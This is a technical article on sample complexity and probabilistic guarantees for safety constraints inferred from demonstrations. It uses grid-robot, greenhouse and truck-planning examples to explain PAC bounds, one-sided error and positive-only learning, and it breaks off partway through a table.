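# How many demonstrations make a policy safe: sample complexity and probabilistic guarantees for constraints inferred from behaviour

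## What a safety guarantee from demonstrations can say

Constraint inference means working out what an agent must not do from records of others who never did it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act so as to collect reward, call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It is needed for rules that people follow easily but have trouble writing down. For example, drivers merging onto a motorway leave a gap that shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why engineers might recover such a rule from recorded driving instead of specifying it by hand. An agent that has recovered the rule can then follow it when planning new tasks.

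The number of demonstrations needed to make a plan safe can differ greatly from the number needed to make it useful. Few mathematical results address either number. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) notes that existing methods have few theoretical guarantees on how accurately they recover a constraint. The guarantees that do exist differ in what they count and what they bound, so their definitions are especially important.

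### A floor with two forbidden cells

A courier robot works on a floor of fifteen cells. It starts at A2, delivers to E2, and moves one cell north, south, east or west at a time. The boards at C1 and C2 are rotten, which the human couriers know but the robot does not.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | | |
| **2** | start | | rotten | | goal |
| **1** | | | rotten | | |

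The standard model of such a situation is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The process has a set of states (here, the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, or sometimes a whole policy, of an expert who broke no rule.

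If each move reduces the reward by one unit, the best delivery on a sound floor takes four moves straight along row 2. The couriers take six because they have to pass through C3, which they can do by four different routes. Together these routes cover nine cells and miss six: the unsound C1 and C2, and the sound A1, B1, D1 and E1. The true safe set therefore has thirteen cells, while a robot that trusts only cells where it has seen a courier has an inferred safe set of nine.

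"Never step on C1 or C2" is a hard constraint, which Zhang and colleagues write as a condition that must hold with probability 1 at every time step. Much of the theory uses a softer form, the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). Each state and action carries a cost, and a policy is feasible if its expected total cost over a run, usually with later steps discounted, does not exceed a threshold. Suppose each step onto a rotten cell costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1. A policy that takes the shortcut through C2 in one run out of ten has an expected cost of exactly 0.1, so it is feasible. It is also the best feasible policy, because each shortcut saves two moves. With a threshold of zero and no negative costs, the soft form is equivalent to the hard one.

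The soft form is useful when the hard constraint cannot be met. If a robot leaving C3 slips south into C2 one time in twenty, no delivery satisfies the hard constraint, but the couriers' detour, with an expected cost of 0.05, satisfies the soft one. But a theorem that keeps a policy "safe" in a constrained MDP may allow some runs to go through the floor. The best policy may also have to randomise, as it does here. This need to randomise is one reason why inferring a reward from the couriers, instead of a constraint, can yield unsafe policies, as *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves.

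### What is random in a PAC guarantee

Most of the results are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) traces this form to Leslie Valiant's work on classification. The user picks an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A learner meets the PAC standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data it receives, its output has error at most ε.

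δ bounds the chance of drawing an unlucky set of demonstrations, and ε bounds the learned rule's error on a fresh draw. Suppose a hundred firms each record their own couriers and run the same learner with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. On average, no more than five of them get a rule whose error exceeds 1 per cent because their recordings were unlucky. Each of the others has a rule that may still fail on up to one fresh draw in a hundred. The constraint itself is not random; the boards at C2 were rotten before anyone walked there. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the same structure as two nested layers of probability, and notes that the inner layer can be undesirable in safety-critical applications. More data can shrink ε, but any ε above zero still allows a rare and catastrophic failure.

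Guarantees also differ in whether a "fresh draw" is a single state, a whole run or a new task. A 1 per cent error per state is a much weaker guarantee than 1 per cent per run.

In constrained problems, "error" usually covers both lost reward and constraint violation. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's reward falls within ε of the best feasible reward and every expected cost exceeds its threshold by at most ε. A policy can meet that definition and still be infeasible. If the threshold is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the robot may go through the floor in fifteen runs out of a hundred, when the constraint allows only ten.

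Sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices, or that any learner needs, for such a guarantee. The unit changes from paper to paper:

- Chen and colleagues count single transitions, each a state, an action and the state that followed.
- HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues count samples of each state-action pair, which a simulator supplies on request.
- Lindner and colleagues count expert policies, and separately the trajectories it takes to estimate how each policy behaves.
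- Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, count tasks.
- Where an expert answers questions about behaviour, the natural unit is the label, one "safe" or "unsafe" at a time.

A courier's single walk yields six transitions but only one trajectory and one task, so two bounds that call for the same number of samples may require very different numbers of walks, depending on whether a sample is a transition, a trajectory or a task.

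A sufficient number of samples can also be far larger than a practical one. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues study a learner that knows the costs but not the transition rule. For S states, A actions, N constraints and runs of H steps, they prove that a total of (256/ε²) · S²A · H³ · log(12(N + 2)SAH/δ) samples is enough. For the fifteen cells, four moves, one constraint and runs of six steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 62 billion. This floor can be learned from far fewer samples, but the formula has to hold for the worst possible transition rule. Its value lies in showing how the requirement scales. The number of constraints enters only through a logarithm, while halving ε quadruples the number of samples required.

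### Violation, lost reward and constraint error

A sample bound may control any of three quantities, and a small value of one does not imply a small value of the others.

Most people take a safety guarantee to be about violation, meaning either the chance that the robot's policy steps on C1 or C2, or the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the threshold.

A policy can be safe without being useful. Suppose the robot must fetch a battery from A1. The cell is safe, but no courier ever went there, so a robot confined to the nine cells it has seen finds no plan. In milder cases, it finds a plan but earns less reward. Suppose a parcel at E1 is worth 10 and one at E3 is worth 6, the robot has time to collect only one, and moving carries no penalty. The cautious robot collects the parcel worth 6, although the one worth 10 is also safe to collect. Lindner and colleagues define policy regret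 as the best reward available in the true safe set minus the best available in the inferred one, which is 4 here.

A guarantee can also concern the error of the inferred constraint, which is the extent to which the learned rule disagrees with the real one. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies one such error, the error in the estimated costs. This kind of error is the most natural target for a statistician but the least informative about safety. The cautious robot's rule is wrong about four of the fifteen cells, yet the robot never has an accident. A robot whose only error is to classify C2 as sound has a more accurate rule, but it falls through the floor on every delivery.

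Full accuracy may also be impossible. Kim and colleagues point out that two candidate constraints cannot be told apart from the data if they differ only on states the expert never visits. A learner that knows the couriers want short routes can deduce that C2 is bad, because the couriers went around it even though they used every other cell on the direct line. But they would walk the same routes whether A1 was sound or rotten, so even a million more deliveries from A2 to E2 would not show which it is. Kim and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is too strong a goal, since a learner that will only ever have reason to visit some of the states can be safe without knowing about the rest. This is right, but it assumes someone knows in advance which states those are.

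### Zero error, certain violation

Ordinary PAC accuracy does not guarantee safety here. A machine-learning engineer would normally test a rule on fresh states from the same source as the training data, which in this case are cells where couriers walk. The robot with the single mistake would classify all of them correctly, however large the test set, because its mistake is on C2, where no courier ever walks. Its rule therefore meets the PAC standard with ε = 0.

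A planner then searches for the shortest delivery route under this rule. Only one route takes four moves, and it runs through C2, so the probability of a violation is 1.

Experts give up reward to avoid forbidden states, so the forbidden states that matter are often those that offer the highest reward. Kim and colleagues base their learning method on this observation, treating whatever a reward-maximising policy does and the expert avoids as probably forbidden. A planner will therefore be drawn to the mistakes in the learned constraint that the demonstrations are least able to expose. Steier lists the shift in visited states among the difficulties that sequential decisions add to ordinary classification.

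A short argument shows how large the damage can be. Let the planner's policy run for H moves, and let its visit frequency for a cell be the average share of those H arrivals that land there. Call a cell a trap if it is forbidden and the classifier marks it as permitted. The policy enters only cells marked as permitted, so it can break the constraint only at a trap. Then:

1. The chance of hitting a trap at some point in the run is at most the sum, over the H moves, of the chance of hitting one at that move. This sum equals H times the policy's visit frequency for the traps.
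2. Let C be the largest ratio, over all cells, of the policy's visit frequency to the cell's frequency in the data. The policy's visit frequency for the traps is then at most C times the traps' frequency in the data.
3. Every trap is a classification error, so the traps' frequency in the data is at most the classifier's error ε.

Together these give

**probability of a violation ≤ H × C × ε.**

If the data came from an inspector's survey instead of the couriers' recordings, with one sample in a thousand from C2 and more from every other cell, a classifier that is wrong only about C2 would have an error of 0.001, which is excellent by most standards. One of the four arrivals on the planner's route is at C2, so its visit frequency there is 0.25, and the ratio of that to C2's frequency in the survey is 250. The bound is therefore 4 × 250 × 0.001 = 1, and the robot does fall through every time.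 If the ratio were at most two for every cell, the bound would be 0.008 for four moves, but it would rise to 1 for 500 moves.

Chen and colleagues use nearly the same ratio, taken over state-action pairs and for the optimal policy, to measure how well a fixed data set suits a learner that cannot collect more. The ratio is never below 1, and a value close to 1 means that the data look like the work of an expert. If the recorded couriers broke no rule, C2 never appears in the data, so a planner that goes there even once has an infinite ratio and the bound guarantees nothing. This problem arises with all safe demonstrations, because they never visit a forbidden state.

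### Two ways out

One remedy is to rule out traps by using a learner with one-sided error, which may forbid something permitted but never permits something forbidden. The probability of a violation is then zero however the planner behaves, so the right-hand side of the bound no longer matters. The robot that trusts only cells where couriers have walked is such a learner. It follows the tightest-fit rule of learning theory, which picks the smallest candidate set that contains every example.

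After a single walk through A3, B3, C3, D3 and E3, the robot has seven cells, counting start and goal, and is already as safe as it will ever be. Further walks only add cells it may enter. Suppose one courier in a hundred calls at E1 on the way. The chance that n independent walks all miss E1 is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. So the robot is safe after one demonstration but needs 299 to be 95 per cent sure of being allowed to fetch the better parcel. Lindner and colleagues prove a similar result for constrained MDPs. When the learner knows exactly how the demonstrated policies behave, every policy in their inferred set is safe for any number of demonstrations, and regret falls as demonstrations accumulate. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that returns a constraint at least as strict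 as the true one with the confidence the user asks for, and reports when there are too few expert trajectories to do so.

The other remedy is coverage, meaning data that reach everything the planner might visit, so that C stays small. This is demanding because the classifier's mistakes influence which policy the planner later chooses, so the ratio has to be bounded for every policy it could choose. Research on learning from fixed data sets long assumed such a bound. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) contrasts this assumption with a much weaker one, which requires coverage only of the states and actions that a single optimal policy visits.

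The weaker condition is enough only if the planner is cautious. Chen and colleagues give an example with two slot machines, one paying 1 on average and the other 0, both with noise. The log holds N − 1 plays of the good machine and one play of the bad one, so coverage of the best choice is nearly perfect. A learner that picks the machine with the higher recorded average still loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large N is, because the single play of the bad machine pays 1 or more at least 15 per cent of the time. If the learner instead subtracts from each average a penalty that is large for options with few records, the number of samples it needs grows only in proportion to the ratio for the optimal policy. Treating an unvisited cell as forbidden is an extreme form of the same precaution, and it also means that the data need to cover only one good plan.

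Safe demonstrations never enter the forbidden region, so coverage arguments for constraints need additional information or assumptions. Some methods use additional behaviour that may break the rule, or labels from an expert. Zhang and colleagues generate synthetic trajectories that would achieve higher reward than the expert did, and treat them as evidence of what must be forbidden. Another option is to measure coverage by distance. If the quantity that determines safety changes no faster than a known rate between points, a safe example shows that a small neighbourhood around it is also safe, and a dense enough set of examples shows that a whole region is safe. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* recommends guarantees of this type where a remaining probability of violation is unacceptable.

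### Assumptions that most results share

Every safety guarantee relies on assumptions, however much data there is. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no policy can be certified as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown dynamics. Even the guarantee for the robot confined to nine visited cells relies on a move east taking it east. Results differ in how much they assume about the dynamics, the experts' rewards and how close to optimal the experts are. Almost all of them also make three further assumptions.

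**The guarantee assumes that the demonstrations are safe.** If one courier crosses the unsafe cell C2 unharmed, the robot adds C2 to its permitted cells and keeps it there. Such contaminated data break the one-sided guarantee, and collecting more recordings makes it more likely that at least one is unsafe. Kim and colleagues weaken the assumption in their single-task theorem, which shows that the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most a small amount, whatever the expert's cost was.

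**The true constraint lies in the hypothesis class**, the family of constraints the learner considers possible. Steier calls the corresponding assumption about reward a strong one, since it amounts to saying that the modeller chose the right class. In the floor example, the assumption fails if the learner considers only rectangular permitted regions. The tightest-fit rule then picks the smallest rectangle around the nine cells the couriers used, which is the whole of rows 2 and 3. This rectangle includes a tenth cell, C2, which is rotten. The learner therefore permits a rotten cell even though its data were flawless and it made the most cautious choice its class allowed.

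**The data are assumed to be independent draws** from one fixed distribution, and for many results the future tasks come from that distribution as well. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) makes this assumption for state-action pairs and describes it as common because it allows the use of standard concentration inequalities. Consecutive states on a walk are not independent, because a courier at C3 was at B3 a moment earlier. Chen and colleagues say that the analysis often extends to a single long trajectory, and counting whole trajectories instead of states also avoids the problem. Counting trajectories does not help if they are all alike. A hundred recordings of one courier who always walks along row 3 show the robot only the seven cells that the first recording showed, and a bound calculated as if they were recordings of a hundred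 independent couriers will overstate how much of the floor the robot is ready to use.

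## Learning a permitted region from permitted examples only

If we ignore moves and rewards, the courier robot's task is a classification problem. The true safe set is a set of points, which may be states, actions or whole policies. The learner knows a hypothesis class that contains this set, receives m independent draws from a distribution over permitted points, and returns an inferred safe set. Learning theorists call this positive-only learning. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trace the motivation to Valiant's 1984 remark that one may want to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed without discussing those of non-elephants. Constraint inference methods all start from this problem and add knowledge about costs, dynamics or the experts' aims.

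### The tightest box

A greenhouse controller must keep temperature and humidity each within a safe range. The growers know both ranges by feel, but the controller has only a log of the settings they used. The true safe set is a rectangle in the temperature-humidity plane with sides parallel to the axes. With d measured quantities, it is a box in d dimensions.

The tightest-fit rule returns the smallest such box that contains every logged setting. The true box also contains them all, so the smallest box lies inside it. The controller is therefore safe from the first entry on, like the courier robot, and more data can only shrink the set of permitted settings it wrongly forbids.

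A short proof shows how quickly that happens. For simplicity, assume the settings vary continuously.

1. Inside each of the true box's 2d faces, mark off a slab just thick enough to catch a fresh logged setting with probability ε/2d.
2. If every slab contains at least one log entry, the tightest box reaches into all of them. Whatever it leaves out then lies within the slabs, whose total probability is at most ε.
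3. All m entries miss a given slab with probability (1 − ε/2d)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm/2d).
4. The chance that the log misses any slab at all is therefore at most 2d · e^(−εm/2d). This is no more than δ when

**m ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).**

With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 351 log entries for two quantities and about 2,400 for ten. Here ε is the share of the growers' own future settings that the controller would refuse, and δ allows for an unlucky log, which produces a box that is too small but still safe. Neither measures safety. If the plants tolerate 26 °C but the growers never go above 22 °C, the controller can satisfy the theorem and still never use temperatures between 22 and 26 °C.

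The average error has a simpler bound. If m + 1 settings are placed in random order, the last one falls outside the box around the others only if it alone is the hottest, coldest, dampest or driest. At most four settings can be extremes of this kind, and the last is as likely as any other to be one of them. So the controller refuses a new setting with probability at most 4/(m + 1), which reaches 5 per cent at 79 entries. The larger figure of 351 gives 95 per cent confidence that the box learned from the particular log in hand meets the 5 per cent limit.

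### When a tightest fit exists

A class of regions is intersection-closed if the overlap of any two members is also a member. Boxes are an example, since the overlap of two boxes is either a box or empty. In such a class, a finite set of permitted examples has a unique smallest member containing it, apart from technicalities about boundaries.

Balas Natarajan showed in 1987 that a class over a finite domain is learnable with one-sided error if and only if it is intersection-closed and its VC dimension grows polynomially in the relevant parameters, such as the number of variables. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990) state the result in this form in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 4 for rectangles and 2d for boxes.

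To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose that A and B are both candidates for the true safe set but their overlap is not, and that examples are drawn uniformly from the overlap. The examples look the same whether the true set is A or B, so a learner that never permits anything forbidden must choose a set that lies inside both. Natarajan's setting requires the chosen set to be a candidate, so it can't be the overlap itself and must leave out at least one point of the overlap. If the overlap has twenty points, the learner will wrongly forbid at least 5 per cent of future examples, however many it has already seen.

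In *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, Auer and Ortner improved the bound for the tightest-fit rule on these classes. Their proof uses the fact that at most V examples determine the fit, where V is the VC dimension, just as the four extreme settings determine a rectangle. They peel the examples into shells of at most V points each and show that k misclassified examples must all lie in the first k shells, which limits how many patterns the errors can form. For V of at least 10, the larger of (16/ε) V ln V and (6/ε) ln(7/δ) examples is therefore enough.

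Many natural classes, including boxes, satisfy a further condition on how the determining examples change when one of them is removed. Auer and Ortner prove a bound of **(e/ε)(V + ln(1/δ))** for these classes. With ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 1,251 examples for a ten-dimensional box, about half the number from the slab argument. In two dimensions it gives 381, slightly more than the slab argument's 351. The general formula gives 19,173 in ten dimensions, so the constants matter a good deal when using these theorems to plan data collection.

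Auer and Ortner left open whether every intersection-closed class allows the better rate. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved that the tightest-fit rule achieves it for every such class, up to a constant factor. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the same rule to learn verifiers that check a language model's reasoning step by step, from training data that contain only correct reasoning.

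Forbidden examples would not improve the rate for boxes. Kearns proves in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* that any learner, even one given labelled examples of both kinds, needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε. The tightest-fit rule matches that growth with permitted examples alone.

### The form of the answer

A planner can use an inferred safe set that differs in form from the true one. Suppose a machine may run when at least one of k unknown checklists of conditions on n switches is complete. When k is at least 2, the class of such rules is not closed under intersection, so Natarajan's theorem rules out a learner that returns k checklists and never permits an unsafe setting.

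A learner can still succeed if its answer may take another form. It starts with every possible clause of the form "at least one of these k conditions holds" and deletes each clause that a permitted example violates. Together, the surviving clauses never permit anything forbidden. Liśkiewicz, Lutter and Reischuk, in *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments*, cite ((2n)ᵏ⁺¹ + ln(1/δ))/ε as a sufficient number of examples for this method, or about 160,000 for ten switches and two checklists with ε and δ both at 0.05. They also show how to turn the answer back into k checklists without any unsafe errors, provided that no switch pattern is more than a fixed number of times as likely as another. If the number of checklists may grow with n, the learner needs exponentially many examples even under that restriction, whatever form its answer takes.

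Natarajan conjectured that, when the answer must belong to the class, banning unsafe errors does not change which classes are learnable. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with a class in which every candidate set contains only point 1, only point 2, or both and exactly one further point. Suppose the examples show only points 1 and 2, many times each. The safe answer is the set of those two points, but it is not a candidate. If unsafe errors are allowed, the learner can add a third point chosen at random from a list of N points. On any fixed test distribution, the expected probability of the wrongly permitted point is then at most 1/N, which is small when the list is long.

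That is a reasonable risk in ordinary classification but not in planning, because a planner will use the third point whenever it offers a shortcut, and the point is almost certainly forbidden. Banning unsafe errors therefore limits what can be learned, but in planning the added safety is usually worth that limit.

Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, construct a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the existence of a deterministic learner that always returns a member of the class. The class is defined on an extremely large infinite domain, and the difficulty disappears if the learner may return the intersection of all consistent candidates.

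### Why half-spaces fail

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the greenhouse, it would be a rule that a weighted sum of temperature and humidity must stay below a limit, with the weights and limit unknown. Two half-spaces in the plane can overlap in a wedge, which is not a half-space, so the class is not intersection-closed. This time, allowing the learner to return a region that isn't a half-space does not help.

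The tightest fit is now the convex hull of the log, the smallest convex shape that contains it. (Lindner and colleagues also use a convex hull, but of policies.) Temperature and humidity trace a loop over a day. Suppose the loop is a circle, every point on it is permitted, and the log holds m of those points. The hull meets the circle only at those m points, so the learner rejects the next setting with probability 1, however long the log is. No other learner with one-sided error can do better, because for any point on the circle outside the log, some straight cut excludes that point and keeps all the logged ones.

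Tolerating a few unsafe errors does not make learning possible either. Suppose one of 1,000 points on the circle is forbidden at random, and the log contains 100 draws from the others. The learned rule is then tested on a distribution that gives the forbidden point half the probability and spreads the rest evenly. At least 900 points are missing from the log, and the forbidden one is equally likely to be any of them. If the learner permits half or more of the missing points, then with probability at least one half it permits the forbidden one, which gives an error of at least 50 per cent. If it permits fewer than half, it wrongly forbids at least 450 points, which gives an error of more than 22 per cent. The circle can hold any number of points, so no fixed number of log entries is enough.

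Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, credit Natarajan, Gereb-Graus and Shvaytser with working out which classes fail in this way, and describe the results as largely negative. In 1990, Shvaytser gave a combinatorial criterion for classes that cannot be learned from any polynomial number of permitted examples. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) gives a recent version of the criterion. It uses sets of points in which any single point can be excluded by some candidate in the class that contains all the others. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, the intersections of finitely many candidates have infinite VC dimension. By a classical theorem that Ben-David and colleagues restate, learning from permitted examples is impossible exactly when that dimension is infinite.

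The size of the largest such set, s, also gives a sample bound. Among m + 1 examples, those that each fall outside the tightest fit around the other m form such a set, so there are at most s of them. The learner therefore refuses, in expectation, at most s/(m + 1) of new permitted examples. The bound of 4/(m + 1) for rectangles is a special case.

| Known form of the rule | VC dimension | Largest set from which the class can strike out any one point |
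|---|---|---|
| Rectangle in the plane | 4 | 4 |
| Box in ten dimensions | 20 | 20 |
| All of certain switches on, out of 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Half-plane | 3 | unlimited |
| At least one of certain switches on, out of 60 | 60 | at least 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Large floor of S cells with one rectangular hole | 4 | S |
| Any subset of S cells | S | S |

The VC dimension alone is thus a poor guide to how many permitted examples a learner needs. The two rules about switches have the same VC dimension, but only the first can be learned from a practical number of permitted examples. Kearns proves that for rules of the "at least one" kind, this number has to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of switches, even if the learner can give its answer in any form and has unlimited computing time. This is because permitted examples carry almost no information about such a rule. If thirty of the sixty switches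 matter, only about one random pattern in a billion has all thirty off, so a million random permitted patterns look much the same whichever thirty matter.

A learner also gains nothing from knowing that the floor has a single rectangular hole if it sees only safe walks and is limited to one-sided error. The courier's floor has this form, since C1 and C2 make up a rectangle. For every unvisited cell, a hole covering just that cell fits the data, so the learner has to forbid them all. Helmbold and colleagues give efficient algorithms for rules such as "this rectangle except for that one", but the algorithms need both permitted and forbidden examples.

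Half-spaces can be learned from permitted examples alone when the directions of the possible cuts are known. Auer and Ortner show that their better bound applies to any region bounded by cuts in a fixed set of directions. A box is one such region, with two known directions for each quantity. If an engineer can say which weighted sums matter, the limits on those sums can be learned from the data.

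### No structure at all

Suppose any of S states may be forbidden, independently of the others. The tightest-fit rule then permits exactly the states in the data, like the robot that treats a cell as safe only if it has seen a courier there. The rule wrongly forbids the permitted states that have not yet appeared. The missing mass is the total probability of these states under the distribution of the data.

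A state with probability p stays unseen after m independent draws with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−pm). It therefore adds at most p · e^(−pm) to the expected missing mass. This expression is largest when p = 1/m, where it equals 1/(e·m). Summing over the states gives

**expected missing mass ≤ S/(e·m).**

To bring it down to 5 per cent, the robot needs at most 111 draws on the fifteen-cell floor and 11,037 on a floor of 1,500 cells. A draw is one cell picked at random from a fresh walk. The number of draws grows in proportion to the size of the floor. If the permitted region were known to be a rectangle, 79 draws would be enough for either floor.

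The linear growth is unavoidable. If S − 1 of the states have probability 1/m each and one common state has the remaining probability, the expected missing mass is very close to the bound, and a learner with one-sided error has to forbid every unseen state. Examples of both permitted and forbidden states would not change this, because Kearns proves that any learner needs at least (V − 2)/(128ε) examples when ε and δ are small, and here V equals S.

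Most deliveries use several cells, so the robot's owner may care more about whole walks. In a collection of n + 1 walks, each cell can be unique to at most one walk, so at most S of the walks contain a cell that all the others miss. A new walk therefore leaves the inferred safe set with probability at most S/(n + 1). For 1,500 cells, this bound falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 walks.

In 2020, Nived Rajaraman and colleagues used the missing mass to analyse imitation learning, in which an agent copies what the expert did in each state. At each time step, N recorded runs supply N independent draws of the expert's state, so a fresh expert run is in a state unseen at that step with probability at most S/(e·N). The chance of reaching at least one such state over H steps is at most SH/(e·N). An imitator has nothing to copy there and may lose all its remaining reward, which is at most H if the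 reward per step is at most one. The expected loss is therefore at most SH²/(e·N), and Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the order SH²/N is the best possible for an agent that has only the recordings.

The constraint learner has the same unseen states, but it stays out of them instead of guessing an action there. As long as it always has a permitted alternative, such as standing still, the missing mass reduces its reward but not its safety.

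### One bad demonstration

All of this assumes that every example is permitted, which becomes less likely as the number of demonstrations grows. Suppose each demonstration is unsafe with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The chance that all n are safe is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for 100 demonstrations, 37 per cent for 1,000 and less than 1 per cent for 5,000. If the ten-dimensional greenhouse log has the same error rate, the chance that all 2,400 entries required by the box theorem are safe is only about 9 per cent.

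A bad example does more damage when the learner assumes the permitted region has structure, because the assumption that lets a few hundred examples stand for a whole region also spreads the error across a large part of it. On a floor with no assumed structure, a walk through C2 wrongly marks only that cell as permitted. In a greenhouse whose true limit is 26 °C, one lucky entry at 35 °C stretches the learned box to 35 °C at every humidity it already permits.

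One precaution is to permit a cell only after it has appeared in several walks. Suppose the robot requires three, and one walk in a thousand crosses C2. The probability that C2 has passed this test is about 8 per cent after 1,000 walks and about 88 per cent after 5,000. A fixed threshold only delays the failure, so the threshold has to grow with the data. If the robot instead requires a cell to appear in at least 0.5 per cent of walks, more data makes C2 less likely to pass. But in a long record, sound cells that couriers visit less often than that will probably fail too, and the safety guarantee now depends on an assumed error rate.

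Kearns analyses a harsher setting, in which an adversary chooses the faulty examples. For rules that depend only on how many of n conditions hold, an efficient learner with both permitted and forbidden examples can tolerate a share of faulty examples proportional to ε. With permitted examples only, the tolerable share is proportional to ε/n. Such a learner is especially vulnerable to forbidden cases mislabelled as permitted, because it sees no forbidden examples that could contradict them.

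### Adding unlabelled points

The negative results for half-spaces assume that the learner receives only permitted examples. Two papers from 2025 add unlabelled points, which nobody has marked as permitted or forbidden. For the greenhouse, these could be weather records, and for the robot, a list of cells from the floor plan. They may include forbidden points, but nobody has to break a rule to collect them.

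The basic method considers every candidate region that contains all the permitted examples and picks the one with the fewest unlabelled points. For half-planes, this means moving the boundary toward the permitted examples to exclude as many unlabelled points as possible. Mansouri and Ben-David show that if some candidate is exactly right and the permitted examples are a fair sample of all permitted points, roughly V/ε examples of each kind are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for any class of finite VC dimension V. They also prove that about V/ε permitted examples are necessary even with unlimited unlabelled points, and that half-planes cannot be learned from permitted examples alone.

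Earlier guarantees usually required the learner to know what share of all points is permitted. Mansouri and Ben-David drop this requirement and also allow biased demonstrations. If the experts visit every relevant part of the permitted region at least a fraction r as often as a fair sample would, the number of permitted examples needed rises to about V/(rε). If they visit some part only a tenth as often, the learner needs about ten times as many examples.

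Other relaxations make learning much harder. If the experts' log also includes conditions that never occur where the controller will work, the algorithm has to divide the space into small boxes and use unlabelled points to find out which boxes matter. With ten quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a margin of 0.1 around the boundary of the safe set, there are 10¹⁵ boxes. If no candidate is exactly right and the share of permitted points is unknown, the learner cannot guarantee an error close to that of the best candidate. When 90 per cent of points are permitted, the best possible guarantee is nine times the best candidate's error.

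Lee and colleagues instead relax the assumption about the unlabelled data, which may come from a reference distribution that differs from the true one, as long as no region that is likely under the true distribution is too unlikely under the reference. In the simplest version, the true probability of any region is at most 1/σ times its reference probability. Every class of finite VC dimension V is then learnable from about (V + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)² permitted examples and as many unlabelled points, up to logarithms. A single run of the basic method can fail in this setting, so their algorithm repeats it about 1/ε times, each time on the region where the previous answer was unreliable, and returns the intersection of the answers.

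Both papers bound the total error, which is the chance that the learned rule misclassifies a fresh point in either direction. Neither keeps the error one-sided. A half-plane that contains few unlabelled points can still contain forbidden ones.

A small total error may guarantee little about the courier robot's violations, which are bounded by H × C × ε. Suppose the test points are spread evenly over S cells and the planned route enters H different cells. Each cell on the route has a visit frequency of 1/H and a test frequency of 1/S, so C is S/H and the bound is S × ε. A single misclassified cell gives an error of 1/S, which makes the bound 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until every cell is correct. The unlabelled points could still help decide which unvisited cells to ask an expert about first, while the tightest fit determines where the robot may go in the meantime.

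## Planning with action preconditions learned from successful plans

The tightest-fit rule also works for learning when an action is allowed. In classical planning, each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, facts that it makes true. A truck can drive from A to B only if it is at A, and afterwards it is at B. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It needs the preconditions and effects of every action, and engineers find them hard to write down.

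Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, learn action preconditions from successful plans. Their agent may not experiment, because a failed action would have too serious consequences or would leave it unable to replan. One of their examples is a team of nano-bots delivering a drug inside a patient. The constraints to be learned are the unknown preconditions, and a demonstration is the full sequence of states and actions in a plan that reached its goal. The method does not distinguish between impossible and forbidden actions. If drivers always switch off the engine before loading, "engine off" becomes a precondition of loading, whether the reason is mechanical or a company rule.

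### Two rules and a truck

Stern and Juba illustrate the method with one truck, one package and three locations. Two variables describe the state: the truck is at A, B or C, and the package is at A, B, C or on the truck. There are twelve actions, made up of six drives between locations, three pick-ups and three unloadings. The learner applies two rules to the records:

- **Preconditions:** keep every fact that was true in all the states where a demonstrator took the action.
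- **Effects:** list every fact that was false before the action and true after it in at least one record.

An action that never appears in the records is unavailable to the planner. In the first trajectory, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads. The learner then has four actions:

| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at B |
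| Pick up at B | truck at B, package at B | package on truck |
| Drive from B to C | truck at B, package on truck | truck at C |
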